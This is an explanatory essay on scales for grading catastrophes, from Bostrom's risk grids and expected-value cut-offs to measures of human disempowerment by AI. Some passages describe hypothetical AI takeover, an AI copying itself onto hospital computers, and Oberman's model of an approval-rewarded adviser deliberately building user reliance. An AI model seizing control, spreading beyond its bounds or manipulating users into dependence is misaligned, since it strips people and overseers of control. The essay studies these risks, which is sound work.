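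Whether an event counts as endurable or terminal depends on whether recovery is possible, regardless of how many people die. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, along with a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He added that such an empire could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. The grid failure is likewise endurable for the country but terminal for the 20,000 people it kills, so one event can fall in two cells depending on whose fate the grader considers.

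### Adding later generations

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, expanded the grid to 15 cells. He kept the personal, local and global steps and added two above them. Trans-generational outcomes affect numerous generations, and pan-generational outcomes affect all or almost all future generations. He also renamed intensity "severity" and gave it three steps:

- imperceptible harm, which people barely notice
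- endurable harm, which is significant but does not completely ruin the quality of life
- crushing harm, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life

Existential risks are pan-generational and crushing.

In Bostrom's 2002 grid, "global" covered humankind and its successors together, so only the word "terminal" separated a disaster for one generation from a permanent one. The 2013 grid puts the number of generations on the scope axis. This fits his simplifying assumption that a life of a given length and quality has the same value whenever someone lives it. On that assumption, people born in the year 3000 belong to the affected population just as people in another country do. Like Parfit, Bostrom argued that the main loss in an existential catastrophe is the future. The world wars and the Holocaust hardly show on a graph of world population in the twentieth century,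 and imagining a slightly worse disaster would not convey that loss.

In a note, he extended both axes. "Cosmic" scope would include outcomes that also stop intelligent life from arising elsewhere in the reachable universe, and "hellish" severity would cover states much worse than death. He did not explore either region or say how far above extinction a hellish outcome should rank.

The table places the seven test cases on both grids, assuming that the payment attack and the grid failure each affect one country.

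| No. | Outcome | 2002 grid | 2013 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment attack | Local, endurable | Local, endurable |
| 2 | Grid failure | Local, endurable | Local, endurable |
| 3 | Pandemic | Global, endurable | Global, endurable |
| 4 | Global collapse | Global, endurable | Global or trans-generational, crushing |
| 5 | Extinction | X | X |
| 6 | Permanent disempowerment | X | X by the definition, unclear by the axes |
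| 7 | Conditions worse than death | X | X, or the hellish region |

The 2002 grid puts a pandemic that kills 20 million people, a collapse that kills 4.1 billion, and the thinning of the ozone layer in the same cell. The 2013 grid separates the pandemic from the collapse, because the death of half of humanity counts as crushing on a global scale. The collapse is also trans-generational if a century counts as "numerous generations".

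Permanent disempowerment is harder to place on the newer grid. Crushing severity requires death or a drastic fall in quality of life, but in this outcome nobody dies and incomes rise. A grader who used only the axes might call it pan-generational and endurable. It would then have wider scope than the collapse but lower severity, and a grid cannot rank two outcomes when each is higher on one axis.

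The written definition suggests the opposite. It includes the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for desirable development, and Bostrom applies it even to a future in which progress stops permanently somewhat above today's level, where nobody's life has to get worse. "Crushing" must therefore mean far worse than life could have been, and disempowerment can qualify on that reading.

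Bostrom divides the existential cell into four classes. The first is human extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never comes close to the most advanced technology possible. In flawed realisation, it gets there but uses the technology badly, for instance because unconscious machines have replaced people. In subsequent ruination, it gets there with good prospects but later loses them permanently. He considers the last three classes comparable in seriousness to extinction. The classes sort catastrophes by what goes wrong rather than by severity.

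### How large a loss is drastic

Bostrom gives no figure for a "drastic" loss. Greaves makes the cut-off explicit as a fraction, α. In her formula, an event is an existential catastrophe if

E(before) − E(after) > α × (E(before) − E(extinct))

where E is the expected value of the future, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. E(extinct) is the expected value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. She suggests 90 percent for α but thinks 50 percent would also be reasonable. The concept is itself vague, and she wants the cut-off to reflect that.

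Suppose immediate extinction would lose 100 units of expected value. An event that lost 70 units would be an existential catastrophe at a cut-off of 50 percent but not at 90 percent. The formula compares continuous quantities, but the cell shows only whether a loss reaches the cut-off. At 90 percent, a loss of 89 units falls outside the cell, while a loss of 91 falls inside and gets the same grade as a loss of 100.

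The collapse followed by recovery is far from the line at either cut-off. Bostrom describes a delay of even several million years as "brief" because he has in mind a civilisation that could last billions of years. By that standard, losing a century matters very little, even though 4.1 billion people die in the collapse.

### Maximising the chance of an OK outcome

Bostrom based a rule he calls maxipok on this line. Under this rule, people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", defined as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

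The argument for maxipok rests on how many people could live in the future. If Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, the future holds at least 10^16 lives of normal length. Lowering the chance of losing them all by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point is then worth 10 billion lives in expectation. Preventing the global collapse would directly save 4.1 billion. It would also change the chance of an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom thinks this indirect effect, good or bad, would almost certainly be larger than the direct benefit of saving even a billion lives.

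Maxipok treats every outcome outside the existential cell as equally OK, so moving the cell's cut-off can change which policy it recommends. Suppose policy A has a 10 percent chance of extinction and otherwise leads to a future worth 30 of a possible 100 units, while policy B has a 20 percent chance of extinction and otherwise leads to a future worth all 100. If the cut-off is a loss of 90 percent of possible value, A's future is OK because it loses only 70 units, and maxipok recommends A because its chance of an OK outcome is 90 percent and B's is 80 percent. If the cut-off is a loss of 50 percent, A can never lead to an OK outcome, and maxipok recommends B. The expected value is 27 units for A and 80 for B.

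Maxipok works well if nearly every possible future is either close to the best or close to worthless. If many futures fall in between, following it can mean giving up a great deal of value for a small gain in safety. Bostrom offers it only as a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral aims. The online essay *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues more broadly that heuristics have become built into the vocabulary of existential risk and draw people away from calculating expected value.

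### A six-colour scale

Bostrom left probability off his grids, though he noted that it could be a third axis. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale*, proposed a colour code based mainly on probability and modelled on the Torino scale for asteroid danger. If researchers know roughly how likely a danger is to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, that probability sets the colour, which they may adjust for severity and other factors.

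For the most serious dangers, including AI, nobody knows the probability. The colour then shows how much preventive effort the danger calls for.

| Colour | Effort called for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| White | None | The sun's growth into a red giant |
| Green | Observation and minor measures | Asteroid impact |
| Yellow | Major programmes and investment | Natural pandemic, supervolcano, global warming |
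| Orange | A project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb | Synthetic biology, nanotechnology, full-scale nuclear war |
| Red | Strict, centrally enforced regulation | AI |
| Purple | A war footing | Any existential risk that is imminent |

In an online summary, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that the right level of prevention often depends little on the exact probability. Experts could then tell a government that AI is a red risk without having to defend a percentage.

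The colours reflect more than severity. An asteroid that killed everyone and an AI system that killed everyone would be equally severe, but the asteroid danger is green and the AI danger is red. The seven test cases cannot be placed on the scale because they have no probabilities. A red rating is also not good evidence that AI needs strict regulation, because experts choose the colour for AI by first deciding how much prevention it needs.

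A reader of the summary asked why global warming was only yellow, since some warming this century seems likely to cause problems. The reply distinguished moderate from runaway warming and suggested that a global catastrophe should probably be more like a one-time event, because otherwise many other things, such as cancer, would qualify.

### Atrocities in a lesser class

Bostrom's 2002 grid classes genocide as local and the world wars as endurable. He wrote that even the worst disasters in history, seen from the perspective of humankind as a whole, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, calls this view callous and dangerously close to rationalising the suffering of oppressed peoples on the grounds that something of humanity survived. The chapter also argues that genocide threatens the whole species, because those who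 commit it try to permanently remove some ways of being human. It quotes the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte, who writes that Indigenous peoples have already endured the collapse of ecosystems and cultures that others now dread.

Bostrom said that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable or not very serious, and he gave genocide the highest intensity on his grid. Having a separate category for existential risks also fits the practical point he made with Cirkovic, that nobody can learn from an existential disaster afterwards.

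The objection is stronger when someone uses the grid to measure severity. "Endurable" describes the prospects of humanity as a whole, so it applies to the global collapse even though half of humanity dies. The Second World War gets the same grade as the thinning of the ozone layer. Printing the death toll beside the cell would answer much of this objection, but it would not help with harms such as slavery, which a death toll mostly misses.

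The chapter is less convincing when it claims that only an event with no survivors could qualify as existential, so that nobody could ever confirm one. That is true of extinction, but people would survive permanent enslavement and could witness it.

### What counts as humanity's potential

*Endgame Philosophy* also objects to defining catastrophe by lost potential. It argues that this definition turns a glorious posthuman future from a possibility into an obligation, because any lesser future counts as a failure.

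An example Bostrom gave in 2002 shows that whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on what people find desirable. If a large part of a good future is that people alive today live to see it, then a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation 80 years from now would count as one, because most of them would be dead by then. He did not try to settle whether to define "desirable" that way.

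By 2013 Bostrom accepted that the idea of existential risk depends partly on values. Extinction and stagnation can be defined descriptively, but identifying a flawed realisation requires a value judgement. He responded to disagreement about values by arguing that people may be wrong about what matters, so they should preserve their ability to find out and to steer the future accordingly. This gives even a critic of his posthuman ideals a reason to avoid extinction and permanent dictatorship, since both remove options. The argument is less persuasive against a society freely and permanently choosing to stay near today's level of technology, an outcome his definition puts in the same cell as extinction.

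Greaves examines several ways to make "potential" precise. One defines it as the value of the best future that remains possible. She tests this definition on a global dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so potential in this sense has not fallen, although a good future has become very unlikely. If a good future is worth 100 units and life under the dictatorship is worth 2, the expected value drops from 100 to about 3. She concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value. *Existential risk and existential hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) had already proposed a definition based on expected value.

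Greaves's alternative definition counts the value an event actually destroys. Under that definition, nobody can be certain that a dictatorship is an existential catastrophe while it might still fall, and the global collapse among the test cases would never be one, because its survivors recover. Under the expected-value definition, the collapse might count as one at the time. If the evidence just after the collapse suggested only a 30 percent chance of recovery, and a future without recovery would be worth almost nothing, the expected loss would be about 70 percent, which meets one of her two cut-offs but not the other. The collapse's place in the grid then depends on a probability, even though the grid is supposed to show only how bad the outcome is.

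A further problem with expected value is that news can change it. Greaves imagines a regime that has used AI to make itself permanent, which only its inner circle knows. If the public found out, expectations for the future would fall sharply, and a careless definition would count the discovery as the catastrophe. She proposes counting only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal about things that had already happened. The takeover is then the catastrophe, even if nobody recognises it for decades.

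Her preferred definition is an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She includes "permanent" to exclude a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people and tortures them briefly, after which life returns to normal. The total loss might equal that of extinction, but she considers this case unrealistic and wants the term to focus attention on lasting losses.

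### Catastrophes that build up slowly

The grids grade one outcome at a time, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how AI could cause an existential catastrophe through a series of harms that each look minor. These harms interact and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh calls this the accumulative view and contrasts it with the usual "decisive" view, in which an abrupt large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes extinction or permanent decline.

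Her example, set in 2040, is called MISTER, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 percent own over 70 percent of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, distrustful governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

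Before the cyberattack, a grader would probably have rated each of these problems endurable. The existential cell would have stayed empty, because the grid has no rule for combining several entries into a larger one. The cyberattack's severity also depends on when it happens, since the same blackout might kill thousands in a stable society but start an irreversible collapse in the world of 2040.

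Kasirzadeh's distinction concerns causes, so it does not make outcomes harder to grade. A permanent collapse goes in the existential cell whether it takes a day or 20 years. But people who use scope and severity to sort dangers in advance, as she says they typically do to separate social risks from existential ones, may leave out the harms that add up to a collapse. Bostrom's early work did allow for gradual catastrophes. One of his 2002 categories, "whimpers", covers civilisations that slowly and irrevocably lose what people value, but only if they have already reached an advanced posthuman stage.

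One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without causing extinction or permanent decline. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can spread quickly, but most of the world recovered, so it does little to show that a collapse would be permanent. MISTER is a thought experiment, and she calls for simulations to test the idea.

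Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh argues that this complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring. She thinks decisive risks need central controls like those on nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks need many bodies that watch different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators look for signs of a banking crisis. Those bodies would need to know how much accumulated damage a society can take before collapse becomes likely, and she leaves that threshold to later research.

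## Grading by recovery time and by the share of the future lost

Two collapses may kill the same number of people, yet society might recover from one within a century and never recover from the other. A severity scale can distinguish them by recovery time or by the estimated share of humanity's possible future value that each destroyed.

### Recovery time

Recovery time is on a ratio scale, but it often ranks catastrophes differently than the death toll does. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima, but about a decade later it had as many residents as before the bombing. Rome shrank sharply in the fifth century and did not pass its ancient peak of about a million people until the 1930s.

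Recovery time depends on what has to recover. If the world's population regrows at 0.7 percent a year, it would make up the pandemic's 20 million deaths in four months, the global collapse's 4.1 billion in 99 years, and the loss of 99 percent of humanity in about 660 years. Industry might recover much sooner or much later than the population.

According to the blog post *How long until recovery after collapse?*, recovery time depends on how complex the society was, how much it lost and what level it has to regain. A return to farming is a much lower standard than a return to industry. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, require only enough capacity for a viable human future, not the return of today's institutions or technologies. A world of farming villages might or might not meet that standard.

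Recovery time has a ceiling at "never". Extinction and permanent disempowerment share that grade, along with every other permanent loss, however large or small.

### Life after a collapse

Few people have studied recovery from a global collapse. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that no university has a department for it and that governments have little reason to plan for a future in which their countries may not exist.

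In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, Rodriguez (2020) defined a collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial food, water and power, for more than six months. She thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that a disaster killing half of humanity but leaving infrastructure and climate intact would lead to extinction within about a generation. She doubted that such a disaster would even cause a global collapse, though some researchers she consulted disagreed.

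If a collapse did follow, she expected leftover food and supplies to keep some survivors alive for one to ten years. During this "grace period" they could learn to farm, hunt and gather. She expected several tens of millions of people to survive indefinitely after that, so most of the 4.1 billion initial survivors would also die.

Rodriguez estimated that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. The number is so low partly because she thought 100 to 1,000 people could be enough to repopulate the Earth, and partly because survivors would live in scattered groups, which would face different droughts, diseases and conflicts. The table shows her calculation for 8 million survivors, assuming each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out.

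| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | Almost zero |
| 10,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

She considered a 99 percent chance of dying out implausibly high for the larger groups. But the calculation treats the groups' fates as independent, and she acknowledged that any correlation would make extinction more likely. For example, if there were a 10 percent chance of a shock that killed every group, such as a pathogen that an AI system kept releasing, the chance of extinction would be at least 10 percent no matter how many groups there were.

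The historical evidence is mixed on whether people could survive without modern infrastructure. Humans did so for most of their existence, and Rodriguez estimated that 1 to 2 billion people are subsistence farmers today. But well-equipped European explorers often starved in places where local people thrived. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did.

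Survivors might also never recover. Rodriguez left out the chance that they would remain at a low level of technology forever or end up in a permanent dystopia. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), considers both extinction and unrecoverable collapse unlikely, though not impossible. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, because they could be much worse than today's.

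The online essay *Fruit picking as an existential risk* is mainly about how repeated catastrophes could keep setting civilisation back. In a discussion of the essay, its author worries that people who study existential risk treat recovery over long periods as trivial without much argument, although many who have looked into it think it could be very hard.

Long recoveries are more dangerous because they leave more time for something else to go wrong. If natural disasters have a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity each year, a recovery that takes 10,000 years has a 99 percent chance of finishing. If leftover weapons raise the annual risk to one in 1,000, even a recovery that takes a century has only about a 90 percent chance.

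### Four layers of irreversibility

Early in an incident, officials rarely know how long recovery will take. Gomez and colleagues include irreversibility as a separate criterion in their test for escalating AI incidents and assess it in four steps, or layers. The examples in the table apply these layers to an AI system that has copied itself onto hospital computers.

| Layer | What to check | Example |
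|---|---|---|
| Containment | Whether people can stop the spread | No new hospitals are affected |
| Control | Whether people can direct the system again | Staff can shut down every copy |
| Technical state | Whether people can restore the machines and data | Patient records are back |
| Societal state | Whether people can restore how society worked before | Patients trust the hospitals again |

An incident can be only partly reversible. Gomez and colleagues' test cases include the Pravda network, more than 280 websites that planted pro-Kremlin disinformation in data used to train AI models. An audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated its claims 33 percent of the time. Developers could retrain the chatbots, but that wouldn't change the minds of people who had already believed the claims. The framework escalated this case and a related influence campaign partly because of their irreversibility.

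The criterion covers permanent damage in one country that affects others. Gomez and Machado explain that it applies when the harm alone is not severe enough for escalation. A small but permanent loss can therefore get attention that it would not get under a five-level severity rating.

Layers let officials grade permanence without estimating what humanity might achieve in a million years. Officials still have to predict whether society can recover, and the answer depends on the time limit, since trust that can't be rebuilt in five years might be rebuilt in fifty. The layers also don't measure how much has been lost, so an archive and a democracy would both fail at the last layer if they were destroyed forever.

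### The future-value fraction

The size of a permanent loss can be written as a fraction:

severity = (value expected before − value expected after) ÷ value expected before

Both values are expected values, as in Greaves's formula. The fraction is 0 if an event changes nothing and 1 if it destroys all of the future's expected value. It exceeds 1 only if the future after the event is worse than no future at all.

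Suppose the expected future was worth 100 units before the global collapse, that a full recovery would restore all 100, and that failure to recover would leave nothing. The test case stipulates a recovery within a century, but people living just after the collapse could only estimate the chance of one. At a 95 percent chance, the expected value afterwards is 95 units:

(100 − 95) ÷ 100 = 5%

At a 50 percent chance, it is 50 units:

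(100 − 50) ÷ 100 = 50%

Both cases have a death toll of 4.1 billion, but the second is ten times as severe. A disaster that killed 820 million people and left a 50 percent chance of recovery would also score 50 percent. It would rank far above the collapse with a 95 percent chance of recovery, despite killing a fifth as many people.

In their 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of most expected value. If "most" means more than half, a collapse counts as an existential catastrophe when the chance of recovery is 49 percent but not when it is 51 percent. They also considered the opposite, an "existential eucatastrophe", which leaves much more expected value than there was before. If an event doubled expected value, the share lost would be −100 percent.

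Successive losses compound, so their percentages cannot be added. If two disasters each destroy half of the future's remaining value, together they destroy 75 percent of its original value.

The next table applies this section's measures to the seven test cases, using the same 0.7 percent growth rate and the two chances of recovery from the collapse.

| No. | Outcome | Time to regain the population | Earliest layer never restored | Share of the future lost |
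|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment attack | No deaths | None | Near 0 |
| 2 | Grid failure | 3 hours | None | Near 0 |
| 3 | Pandemic | 4 months | None | Near 0 |
| 4 | Global collapse | 99 years | None, or society | 5% or 50% |
| 5 | Extinction | Never | Society | 100% |
| 6 | Permanent disempowerment | No deaths | Control | Depends on the future that follows |
| 7 | Conditions worse than death | No deaths | Society | Above 100% |

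The first three outcomes score near 0 on the assumption that they do not affect later risks. If the pandemic raised the chance of later extinction from 10 to 11 percent, it would destroy about 1.1 percent of the expected future (1 percentage point out of 90). Nearly all of its severity would then come from an indirect effect that nobody could measure.

### Whether futures fall into two clusters

Some people expect nearly every possible future to be either close to the best or close to worthless, which would suit Bostrom's maxipok rule. If they are right, the fraction would mostly track the probability of a good future, and sorting final outcomes into two categories would lose little information.

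*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying two factors. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a future with almost no value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one. If Surviving is 90 percent and Flourishing is 10 percent of the value of the best possible future, the expected value is 9 percent of that best possible value. Halving either factor halves the expected value, so a permanent decline in how well people live can score the same as a large rise in the risk of extinction.

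They think Flourishing may be low because a future can fail in many subtle ways. In one of their models, the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. Three factors at 0.7 give a middling value of 0.34, while ten give 0.03. The online critique *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that hundreds of factors could make the average future worth 10^-20 of the best, and that the model leaves out futures with negative value. With enough factors, the model therefore puts most futures near zero, although it was meant to show that futures need not cluster near worthless or near perfect.

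The best argument for two clusters is that the best futures are a narrow target, but some societies might aim for them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet powered flight is common because engineers aim for it. A society that understood what was valuable and pursued it might get close to the best future, while one with other aims would miss almost all of the value, so few societies would end up in between.

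But a society can also devote only part of its resources to what is valuable. Suppose groups with different values permanently divide the available resources, and only one group, with 30 percent of them, pursues what is valuable. If value rises in proportion to resources, that future is worth 30 percent as much as the best possible one. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, Moorhouse and MacAskill's summary of their work, describes compromise between groups as one possible route to a near-best future. Compromise could also achieve only part of that value.

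This reply seems stronger than the case for two clusters because it requires only that a partial success can last, though neither side has data. Even if all finished futures fall into two clusters, the fraction remains continuous, because the chance of reaching the better cluster can be any number from 0 to 1.

An event can also score close to 100 percent and still leave a wonderful world. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, from April 2026, describes a "common-sense eutopia" that is radically better than today's world but worth only a tiny share of the best feasible future. Suppose humanity has a 1 percent chance of a future worth 100 units and otherwise gets a common-sense eutopia worth 0.001. An event that rules out the best future loses 99.9 percent of expected value. Extinction scores almost the same, at 100 percent, even though the first event leaves everyone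 living far better than today.

### Estimating the value of the future

The fraction has the future's total value in its denominator, and nobody can estimate that. In the collapse example the unknown value cancels out, leaving 1 minus the chance of recovery, but this result assumes that the recovered world would be as good as the original. If its politics made it worth 20 percent less, a 95 percent chance of recovery would give a severity of 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 24 percent. The loss that concerns Belfield would then account for 19 of those 24 percentage points, and the chance of never recovering for the other 5.

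The denominator also shrinks as the outlook gets worse. An event that destroys 10 units scores 12.5 percent if the future was worth 80 units and 50 percent if it was worth 20. Two experts who disagree about the danger from AI would therefore grade the same loss differently.

Discounting can change the results even more. Suppose every year of the future is equally valuable, recovery is certain and the century of collapse has no value. Without discounting, a future of a billion years loses 0.00001 percent of its value. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, the loss is 9.5 percent. At 3 percent, a rate that economists often use for money, it is 95 percent, so a collapse followed by a complete recovery counts as almost as bad as extinction.

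The score also depends on views about population. Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be bad only for people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, the death of half of humanity destroys at least half of the value at stake, whatever the chance of recovery, so the score behaves like the share of the population killed. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) also distinguishes unbounded views, on which value can grow without limit, from bounded ones. A civilisation that never leaves Earth might lose nearly everything on an unbounded view and very little on a bounded one.

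If all future lives count equally, today's victims barely affect the score. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, the 4.1 billion deaths in the collapse are 0.00004 percent of the total. Beard and Torres (2024) describe an approach to existential risk that grew out of longtermism, a view that gives great weight to future generations. The approach aims to create as much value as possible, and they contrast it with work that draws on disaster studies and public policy. As with the grids, the death toll could be printed beside the fraction so that a high chance of recovery doesn't obscure 4.1 billion deaths.

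## Measuring permanent loss of human control when few or none die

The sixth test outcome is permanent disempowerment in which nobody dies and incomes rise. Measures based on deaths or money therefore don't capture the loss, and Stix and colleagues left such futures out of the scenarios they priced. Grading this outcome requires a measure of what people can still decide and bring about.

The word "disempowerment" covers several losses. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes three that could follow if AI systems seized power. Domination means the systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they would not otherwise do. Incapacitation means people lose the ability to build a good daily life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful activity. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

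One of these losses can occur without the others. Rich AI systems could hire people on good terms, gaining power over them without making their daily lives worse. In the sixth outcome, people are completely disenfranchised but hardly incapacitated. Whether AI systems also dominate them depends on what makes power legitimate. Bales's example of legitimate power is a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. He thinks power used for the holder's own ends is domination even if the people under it happen to benefit.

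Bales treats disempowerment as a matter of degree and mostly sets aside how bad each form would be. He defines disenfranchisement for humanity as a whole, so a dictator who used AI to rule the world alone would not disenfranchise humanity, because a human would still be making the decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that it depends on who holds it and at what level. A driver who follows a phone's directions, for example, has given up control of the route but still chooses the destination. A measure of lost control therefore has to specify who loses control and over what.

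### Shares of work, spending and decisions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without a sudden takeover. In their view, economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because they cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems took over these roles, people might still vote and shop, but institutions would have less reason to respond to them.

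This argument suggests measuring how much of each activity still depends on people. The table lists some possible indicators.

| Indicator | Current value | How it could change without a loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of output | About 60% in the US | People retire early and live on shares they own and vote |
| Consumer spending as a share of output | About 70% in the US | Voters choose to build more railways and power stations |
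| AI's share of output | Depends on how one credits joint work by people and AI | People own the systems and decide what they produce |
| Share of decisions that AI makes | Small, as Kulveit and colleagues describe the economy | Spam filters and thermostats make more trivial choices |
| Share of songs, films and news that AI makes | No settled way to count it | People commission the works and choose which ones spread |
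| Share of laws that AI drafts | No settled way to count it | Elected legislators amend the drafts and vote on them |

Labour's share of US output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, so it shows no loss of control so far. A fall would not necessarily mean that people had lost control, since a society whose members lived on income from shares could have a labour share close to zero and still govern itself. Indicators like this one measure the human participation that has given people leverage, but people might keep that leverage in other ways.

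Some indicators could also look healthy while people were losing control. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, AI gradually takes over every task. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so they would be a misleading indicator for much of the transition. Election turnout could likewise stay high after elected officials had lost the practical ability to change anything.

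Living standards and influence can move in opposite directions. Suppose people now direct all of the world's $111 trillion annual output. Output then grows twentyfold, to $2,220 trillion, and the part people direct doubles to $222 trillion. People are then twice as rich but direct only a tenth of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have more means of expression than ever but little influence within modern states.

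In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Deaths and poverty would then show up in ordinary measures. Whether people could prevent this by holding a tenth of the economy depends on whether the other nine tenths need the same resources, and on who makes the rules for dividing them.

### Power in bits

Researchers have also tried to define power mathematically. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from a measure that Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005 and called "empowerment". It is the channel capacity between a person's actions and the states of the world that follow:

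empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the person's action, S is the resulting state, and I is the mutual information between them, meaning how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among the available actions. Empowerment is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of outcomes a person can reliably choose between. Someone facing eight buttons that open eight different doors has 3 bits of empowerment. If all eight open the same door, the person has 0 bits, regardless of how good the outcome is.

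Heitzig and Potham object that this measure has no clear connection to achieving goals. Their alternative lists many goals a person might have and estimates C(g), the probability that the person would achieve goal g, with a discount for delay. A person's power is then

I = log2 Σ C(g)²

where Σ adds up the squares for all the goals. Squaring makes reliable options count for more. Two certain options give 1 bit, while four options that each succeed half the time give 0 bits.

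The estimates of C also allow for human error. Suppose someone choosing from a menu is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. Their power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options and falls to 1.5 bits with 100, because mistakes become more common. Channel capacity, which does not account for mistakes, rises from 4.2 bits with 19 options to 6.6 with 100. A world in which AI systems offered people a huge number of choices they could not understand would score well on channel capacity and badly on Heitzig and Potham's measure.

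To combine the power of many people, they use

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

where the sum covers every person and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects the least powerful. Take ξ = 1 and ten people with 20 bits between them. If each has 2 bits, P is −1.3. If one person has all 20 bits and the others have none, P is −3.2. Unlike Bales's definition of disenfranchisement, this measure registers the rise of a dictator.

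How strongly the metric protects each person depends on ξ. When ξ is 1 and everyone has 1 bit, large gains to two people can make up for taking a third person's only bit. Ruling out any such trade in a world of 8.2 billion people would require a ξ of about 33. The sum must also cover a fixed list of people, because if it included only the living, each death would remove a positive term and raise the score.

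Long-term power, L, adds up future periods. In a simplified case with all the remaining weights set to 1,

L = −log2 E[Σ γ^t × 2^(−P)]

where E is the expected value, t counts periods from now, P is the power people have in period t, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Suppose one person has 3 bits of power and γ is 0.9. Over a very long series of periods, L is −0.3 if the person keeps that power, −1.0 if they lose it all for the next period only, and −3.2 if they lose it all from the next period on. The score reflects permanence, but only because the model already specifies what will happen in every later period.

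Permanent disempowerment can still raise this measure, because it adds up the power of individuals. Suppose a citizen can achieve 16 private goals with certainty and has one vote among millions in national elections. The vote adds almost nothing, so the citizen has about 4 bits of power. If AI rule then abolished elections but higher incomes raised the number of achievable private goals to 32, the citizen would have 5 bits. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention that one could define the power of groups by their common goals. The collective power of a public that could choose among eight constitutions would then fall from 3 bits to 0 if it had to accept a single one. This version captures the loss of political control, but someone has to decide which groups and common goals to include.

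### Power lost to an adviser

An AI system that can only give advice might seem harmless, because people can ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise acts as they would have anyway. Each message changes the person's reliance:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. The disempowerment index compares two values, both judged by what the person wanted at the start:

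index = value the person could attain alone at the start − expected value the person can attain now

In Oberman's smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task they value at 1 and an easy one they value at 0. Alone, they always choose the hard task, but an adviser recommends the easy one. If they follow the advice 30 percent of the time, they can count on an average of only 0.7 per round, a loss of 0.3. The loss always equals ε, the share of the time they follow the advice, so it can take any value between 0 and 1.

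If each reliance-building message has an η of 0.01 and reliance never fades, reliance (ε) reaches 1 − 0.99^64, or 0.47, after 64 such messages. With Oberman's other settings, an adviser rewarded for the user's approval does best to stop building reliance at about this level, because further gains no longer make up for the immediate approval it loses. If the user's reliance reset to zero after every session, the adviser would benefit from building reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. A gradual loss of control can therefore depend on a sharp threshold in the adviser's incentives.

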